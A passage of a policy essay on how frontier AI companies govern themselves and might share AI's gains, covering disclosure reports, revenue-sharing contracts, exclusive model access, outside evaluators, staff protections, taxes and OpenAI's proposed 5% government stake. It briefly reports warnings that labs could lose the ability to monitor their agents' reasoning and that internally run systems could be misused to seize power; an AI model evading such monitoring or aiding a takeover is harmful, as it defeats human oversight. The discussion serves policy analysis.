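Publication can also make a weak structure look respectable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, 75% for telling outsiders how it governs frontier models. G42 lists the members of its governance board, but all four are company officials: two responsible for AI ethics, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. A company could also publish an agreement but put the important exceptions in a side letter, so it should have to state that no other agreement exists.

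Anthropic disclosed much about its share classes when it went public, largely because securities law required it. OpenAI will have to do the same when it lists.

### A yearly report on who benefits

OpenAI owes the public a yearly report on its mission, and Anthropic has published one voluntarily. Both companies can choose what to measure. Fixing the measures in advance would make it harder for them to report only the good news.

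| Measure | What the company would publish each year | How it could flatter itself |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The cost of each plan in each country, as a percentage of typical monthly income | Quoting a free plan that stops after a few questions |
| Access | Regular users per 1,000 people in each country, for the best model and for the basic one | Counting anyone who opened the app once |
| Delay | The number of months between a model's first customer and its general release | Releasing a weaker model under the same name |
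| Ownership | The percentages held by founders, other staff, the ten largest investors, charities and everyone else | Counting pledged shares as if a charity already owned them |
| Money given away | Cash that reached charities the company and its founders don't control, by country | Counting transfers to the founders' own funds |

A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.5% of a $4,000 monthly income but 20% of a $100 monthly income. By giving the price as a percentage of income, the report would show this 40-fold difference even if the company charges everybody the same price and calls that equal treatment.

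Most of these figures already exist inside the companies. Anthropic's Economic Index, a research series on how people use Claude, has compared usage across countries relative to their working-age populations, and Anthropic's prospectus disclosed each founder's shares. None of the five companies seems to publish the whole set. They could publish it without anyone's consent, and California's attorney general could tell OpenAI that he expects such figures in the report it is already required to submit. An accounting firm could check the figures as it checks revenue.

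However, reporting doesn't make a company share the gains, even if its reports clearly show every year that they are going to the same few thousand people.

### Contracts that outsiders can enforce

OpenAI's profit cap ended because the nonprofit that stood to benefit from it agreed to remove it. A contract with an independent recipient would be harder to end. For example, a lab might promise 1% of its revenue each year to an international health fund that has its own lawyers, shares no directors with the lab, and cannot accept less without court approval.

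A company should compensate the people it has harmed before it pays any dividend. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) attacks the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, points out that corporations regularly pay shareholders and never fully compensate the people their products have harmed.

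Basing the payment on revenue also avoids arguments about what counts as profit. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion on $16 billion of sales in the first half of 2026, although its operations brought in more cash than they used. For those six months, a promise of 5% of profits would have paid nothing, and so would the Windfall Clause, which applies only to enormous profits. A promise of 1% of revenue would have paid $160 million.

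A lab's board could approve such a contract, and the public benefit corporation form gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors broad discretion to do so. Shareholders might object. A lab that had signed could also try to pay less by shifting sales to a subsidiary that hadn't, or by waiting until it was short of money and then offering the fund a choice between a smaller payment and a long lawsuit.

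No frontier lab has signed a contract like this with a public recipient. But OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue under an enforceable agreement, so companies can write such contracts with business partners.

### Limits on exclusive access

Labs now often give their strongest models to a few customers before everyone else. In early April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos only to a few trusted organizations because the model can find security flaws, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The bank JPMorgan Chase has access to cybersecurity models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

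There are good reasons to let defenders use such a model before attackers can. But a large bank that repairs its systems months before its smaller competitors also gains a commercial advantage, and the lab that gave it early access has helped decide which banks are safe.

A lab without a distribution committee could adopt a fixed rule instead. After 90 days, it would have to offer a restricted model on similar terms to every applicant that met published security standards, or explain publicly why it needed more time. The lab could also reserve free places for hospitals, small utilities and public agencies in poorer countries. Managers could evade the rule by writing standards that only giant companies can meet, so an independent party would need to hear appeals.

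The lab's government could also override the rule. On June 12, the US government barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on June 30. Even a generous access policy would therefore have excluded most of the world for over two weeks.

A rule about customers also doesn't cover the lab itself, which is the most privileged user. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may run their best systems internally with less oversight than the ones they sell. The most extreme risk it describes is that a small group could use such systems to overthrow an elected government. The report recommends requiring companies to share selected information with key people inside and outside the company.

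A company could do that by logging who runs large numbers of unreleased agents and why, and letting the guardians read the log at any time. This would also catch less dramatic abuses, such as an executive using an unreleased model to trade for his own account. The people whose use is logged would be the most able to tamper with the log, so the guardians' staff should hold a copy. None of the five appears to have published a deadline for widening access or a rule for logging its leaders' use.

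### Audits and ratings

Altman promised on September 12, 2026, that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Outside evaluation is an advance on having companies assess themselves, but the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

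Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so, which is a valuable safeguard.

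Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, complains that the company often approves every member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they meet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

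All four assessments concern the behavior of models and the safeguards around them. A governance audit would instead check whether the safety committee heard about the suspicious activity in June, whether directors with business ties left the room, and whether anyone has rehearsed stopping a release. A company could commission such an audit at any time. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's agreement with California lets the state's attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, so he might not have to wait for the company to act. However, the charity would then pay for the audit, rather than the company it is supposed to oversee.

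Outsiders can rate companies' governance from public documents without the companies' permission. The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, in which seven experts graded nine companies. On governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. According to the index, it remained unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

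Those grades are weak evidence of how companies will distribute AI's benefits, because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. The evidence also ends on June 3, 2026, before the public knew about Anthropic's Founder LLC or the Hugging Face hack. One of the seven experts leads Encode, which helped write the critical review of OpenAI's restructuring. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't check whether she graded fairly.

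A company can also decline to take part. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The F that xAI received has no legal effect, so a rating works only if employees, customers or investors care about it. Adding two or three measures of who benefits from AI would at least let them compare companies on that issue.

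### Staff who object

Guardians and auditors often learn about problems from employees. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the line, and managers aren't allowed to punish anyone for pulling it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for AI labs. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on a decision would challenge it before it is made, the record would show whether the challenge changed anything, and only an outside supervisor would see the challenger's name.

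OpenAI showed how much such protection matters when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In a fuller statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never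 dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied leaking any intellectual property.

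In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three dismissed safety researchers said that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, and that it would have said so in any case.

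Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, and OpenAI may have legal reasons not to say what it was. Either way, an engineer who doesn't know what they did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the easiest way to be safe is to stop talking to outsiders.

A modest rule would have helped whichever account is true. Before a company dismissed anyone who worked on safety or dealt with assessors, it would give written reasons to a guardian committee with its own lawyer. The committee would examine the evidence in private and publish a short finding on whether the reasons were genuine. The company would have to agree to this, and it might reasonably ask for the power to suspend the person's computer access during the review. The rule would also have to cover the closing of whole teams, or a company could evade it by closing a team instead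 of firing one person. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years.

Staff also have to trust a written policy for it to work. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the approved list can contact Apollo's assessors, but the company must be informed before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer has no confidential way to speak to them.

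California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to public officials or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect reports to private groups such as METR. It also wouldn't protect an employee who objected that an exclusive drug license would leave poor patients without medicine, because the law doesn't cover that kind of danger.

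## What self-governance cannot do

Suppose that Calder, the hypothetical AI company, has adopted every proposed reform. Its charter puts sharing AI's gains ahead of profit, its guardians have a large staff and no business ties, and nobody can remove them for doing their job. Calder would still have competitors and be a small part of the world economy, and most people affected by the guardians' decisions would have had no part in choosing the guardians.

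### Rivals and refusals

Calder has an agent that can process insurance claims, and its guardians refuse to sell it because 100,000 claims handlers would lose their jobs. If rivals sell similar agents to insurers that employ 90,000 of those people, the refusal saves 10,000 jobs, and perhaps only for a year or two. The profits also go to companies that share less than Calder would have.

Anthropic makes this argument about its own industry. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) warned that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to firms that don't. The company said it would support government limits on the pace of job losses if American unemployment reached about 10%, as long as the limits applied to every firm. This position may be correct, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which can keep selling AI agents until the law stops every firm.

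But the argument is much weaker against gifts than against refusals, which competition can make nearly pointless from the first day. If Calder sells its AI tutor at cost in poor countries, a rival can't undo this by charging more, and may have to cut its own price to keep its customers. Over time, though, a rival that spends its profits on computing power could build a better tutor and win those customers back, so competition still limits how much a company can give away and for how long.

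Defenders of self-governance reply that a leading company can change what its rivals do by setting an example or helping to shape the law, but there is little evidence that setting an example works. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its public benefit fund on October 18, 2026, and that by the next day Elon Musk was promising one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027. Musk may have felt some pressure to match a competitor, or he may have planned the gift anyway, and so far he has only promised it.

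Law is more promising because it binds rivals that would ignore a company's example. Companies that want to cooperate may also need it. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so five labs that jointly promised not to automate claims handling could be taken to court. A leading company that asks Congress for a rule covering everyone avoids that problem, though an American rule wouldn't stop an insurer in Brazil from buying a Chinese AI agent.

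### Wages, prices and other companies' profits

A developer's profit is also small compared with the sums that AI could shift elsewhere in the economy. In a hypothetical year, world output is $120 trillion, Calder gives its entire $100 billion profit to the poor, and labor's share of world income falls by 0.6 percentage points. Workers receive $720 billion less than they would have at the old share, more than seven times Calder's gift. Even a fall of 0.1 percentage points, or $120 billion, would exceed the gift.

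The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, found that labor's share of income fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, as Human Resources Online reported. That change is not extreme, and generative AI can't have caused much of it, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. But the ILO warned that generative AI could push the share down further, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024).

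Workers' total income can rise even if their share of the economy falls. If labor's share fell from 52% to 51.4% while AI made the world economy 5% larger, workers as a group would earn almost 4% more, though the claims handlers might still earn nothing.

The best current evidence suggests that users have gained more from generative AI than its developers have. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated that Americans got $97 billion of consumer surplus from it in 2024. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they actually pay. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together took in about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

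A later working paper, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the March average by the number of users and by 12 months puts the yearly surplus at $172 billion. The median answer was $11.40, so a minority of users get most of the benefit.

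These figures are a partial answer to the argument about scale. A company's decisions about what its free version can do and what its paid version costs may matter more to the public than what it does with its profits. But a claims handler replaced by AI can't pay her rent with consumer surplus, and the surveys leave out what insurers save by replacing her.

Developers' revenue has also grown a lot since 2024. Anthropic alone took in $35 billion worldwide in the 12 months to September 2026, so users' lead over the companies has probably narrowed.

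In a much worse case, almost nothing would reach workers. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes the American economy about 35% larger after 30 years than it would have been without it, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. The scenario is an illustration, with no estimate of how likely it is. Those owners would include shareholders in insurers, banks and every other business that uses AI well, and Calder's guardians have no authority over any of them.

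### Who chose the givers

Even when a company's giving does reach people, they have not chosen who distributes the money. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. At the listing valuation, that is about $300 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has about $200 billion more.

Anthropic's public benefit fund shows how much discretion a company can have over its giving. The fund could be worth around $70 billion, according to Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). It is a limited liability company inside Anthropic, so unlike a private foundation, it doesn't have to pay out 5% a year and can disclose less. In October Anthropic had not said who would choose the recipients, only that the fund might support nonprofits or give money to "specific populations". Choosing between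 laid-off programmers in Ohio and farmers in Burkina Faso is the kind of decision legislatures make about public money, but voters can remove legislators.

This would be a problem even if the givers chose well. If a foundation paid $200 a year to each of a billion people, many would come to depend on the money without having any right to the next payment. Their governments might also hesitate to regulate the company whose shares funded the payments. Fried and Reiter worry about guardians whom investors can't remove, and recipients can't remove them either.

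*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it, and places philanthropy last. Rich owners might keep giving for a long time, but a quarrel among them could end the giving, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on philanthropy. A basic income from the state ranks only slightly higher, since citizens would depend on politicians who no longer needed their labor. But Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor the market doesn't value much.

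The case for private givers is that governments may do the job badly. A legislature can take a decade to pass a tax, and the companies it wants to tax can lobby against it the whole time. Many states couldn't deliver the money even if they had it. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection.

The most serious weakness in the legitimacy argument for government is that governments mainly serve their own citizens. A teacher in Malawi has no more say in the US Congress than on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the Foundation at least has a legal duty to humanity, which includes her. Legitimacy is therefore a good reason for Americans to prefer the US government to a foundation, but a much weaker reason for most of the world. A charity can reasonably pay for a clinic without being elected, but letting one decide alone how a whole society divides its income is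 much harder to defend.

### Taxes, public funds and competition law

Governments have several ways to spread AI's gains, and they differ most in whose gains they can reach.

| Public means | Whose gains it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on profits and capital gains | Every profitable business, including those that only use AI | Companies can shift profits abroad, and a new legislature can cut the rate |
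| Public wealth fund | Any company whose shares the fund owns | Politicians may interfere with its investments |
| Competition law | Developers and suppliers with too much market power | It gives nothing to people who lose their jobs |
| Government stakes in AI companies | A few developers | The government owns part of what it regulates |

Taxes have the widest reach, but the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect about 15% of the extra income if all of it went to capital owners. The average rate for the richest fifth of households is 25.9%. The present system would therefore take the smallest percentage of AI's gains when they were most concentrated. Higher rates would raise more money but discourage some investment.

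Governments might need far more money than any company's charity could provide. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defense and interest. If Anthropic divided its whole $70 billion fund among all Americans, each would get a single payment of about $200.

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them dividends. Dynan and colleagues see some advantages in this over taxing the same companies. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but giving up shares that the public already owns would be harder. Companies also avoid taxes to leave more for their shareholders, and a public fund would be one of them.

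Keeping politicians out of such a fund is difficult but not hopeless. In Canada, according to the Hoover Institution, a board appoints the national pension fund's managers, and changing the fund's governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Norway's fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, is highly regarded, but Norwegian politicians still argue over which companies it should exclude.

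Some governments have already bought stakes in the AI industry. Singapore's wealth fund, GIC, invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price, according to Chong in *'IPO and beyond'*. Abu Dhabi's investment firm MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic after the first day of trading and has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Both funds could buy a share of the gains without relying on a mission guardian, but Malawi doesn't have billions of dollars to invest.

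Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* objects that public ownership would give the government a reason to weaken regulations, suppress competition and push AI into places where it doesn't belong. The worry is reasonable, but it applies partly to taxes too, since a government that taxes profits also gains when they rise. But a general tax brings in money whichever company wins, while a fund that owns the current leaders does better if they stay ahead.

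Competition law affects prices. If it stopped a few developers from dividing up the market or tying customers to one supplier, hospitals and schools would pay less for AI and more of the gain would go to users. But competition law can't help the claims handler, and it might hurt her, because a cheaper agent would give her employer more reason to replace her.

### OpenAI's proposal for a 5% stake

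The *Financial Times* reported on July 2, 2026, that Sam Altman had suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Under the proposal, other leading American developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, would each contribute the same percentage to a single government fund. OpenAI's stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI would donate the shares rather than sell them (The Next Web, 2026).

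Altman had first raised the idea with the Trump administration in early 2025. In June 2026, before Altman's figure became public, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far more drastic bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). Sanders's office expected a fund of $7 trillion that could pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. The bill would also let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans, whereas the talks with the administration centered on voluntary gifts and dividends, according to Fortune.

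OpenAI's 5% alone was worth about $125 for each American. If Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta had matched it, the fund would have held around $800 billion, by The Fulcrum's estimate, or about $2,350 per person. If that fund paid out 4% a year, each American would receive $94 annually.

OpenAI still has not said whether it would issue new shares or use those held by the nonprofit Foundation. Using the Foundation's shares would cost OpenAI's other investors nothing. Not For Private Gain points out that this would favor OpenAI over its rivals, whose investors would have to bear the cost of matching the gift. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the shares won't come from the Foundation.

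Taking the shares from the Foundation would also change who benefits. The Foundation must use its shares for all of humanity, whereas OpenAI's April policy paper proposed a fund that would give a stake to "every citizen", as quoted in Financial Express' *Why does OpenAI want the US government to own a 5% stake*. OpenAI could present the transfer as sharing its wealth more widely, even though shares held for eight billion people would go to 340 million Americans.

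The timing of OpenAI's offer made some investors cynical. The White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The plan would probably also need an act of Congress. The government took its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law, but no such law covers AI labs.

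Axios also raised the problem of a regulator that owns shares in the company it regulates. With a 5% stake, the direct financial conflict is fairly small, and probably less dangerous than officials who call the company a national partner. If delaying a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by $20 billion, the public fund would lose $1 billion, or about $3 per American. With Sanders's 50% stake, it would lose $10 billion, or about $29 per American, although the government would also have more power to order the delay.

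Fortune noted that even a large stake wouldn't necessarily make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. A claims handler in Ohio would get the same $94 as the executive who replaced her with AI.

### Which companies are in favor

Of the five companies, only OpenAI has backed the 5% plan, and none of the others appears to have opposed it publicly. Anthropic, Google and Meta declined to comment, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Reportedly Offers US Government A 5% Stake Worth $42 Billion*. A source told Reuters that the administration had not talked to Anthropic about taking a stake in it, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. Press accounts of the plan don't name SpaceX among the possible contributors.

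Anthropic also wants the government to open investment accounts for all working-age Americans as well as children, starting with people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Shares in AI companies would partly fund the accounts, and the account holders, not officials, would own the investments. Anthropic admits that such accounts grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

Dario Amodei has gone further than his company on taxes. On June 11, 2026, he called on governments to tax AI companies to pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). In a framework published the same month, Anthropic lists public wealth funds, higher capital gains taxes and levies on AI use as options for a severe crisis, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".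 It also says it is willing to pay its fair share.

OpenAI has paid others to develop ideas like these. In August it announced grants to 14 independent projects that will test and challenge its April proposals, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

### Keeping a company from blocking the public

Internal governance can't replace these public measures, but it might keep a company from using its money to defeat them. A board could require the company, and any trade group it funds, to get approval from the company's guardians before opposing a bill that would tax AI profits or give shares to the public. The company would also have to publish its position and any legislation it had drafted. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have such requirements. Anthropic has said that its public benefit fund won't pay for lobbying, but that doesn't restrict the company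 itself.

Sincere guardians should usually let such a tax pass. The OpenAI Foundation would bear only about 22% of the cost. By the same arithmetic as for a price rise, the tax therefore serves the mission unless a dollar of the Foundation's grants does more than about 4.5 times as much good as a dollar of public spending. That could be true if the government wasted the money, or if the grants went to people much poorer than Americans. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so a tax would cost them nothing.

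A complete ban on lobbying would go too far, because companies sometimes know why a bill won't work. For example, a tax on each unit of text a model produces could tax a student's long conversation more heavily than a bank's short, very profitable one. Lawmakers should hear that objection from somebody who understands the billing. They should also know whether the company would accept a better-designed tax that raised as much.

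The rule would have other gaps. It would bind only the company, so its people could still make large political donations with their own money, as Greg Brockman did. Investors and cloud suppliers could still lobby for themselves. A broad tax on capital would also cost insurers and banks a great deal, and Calder's guardians couldn't stop them from fighting it.
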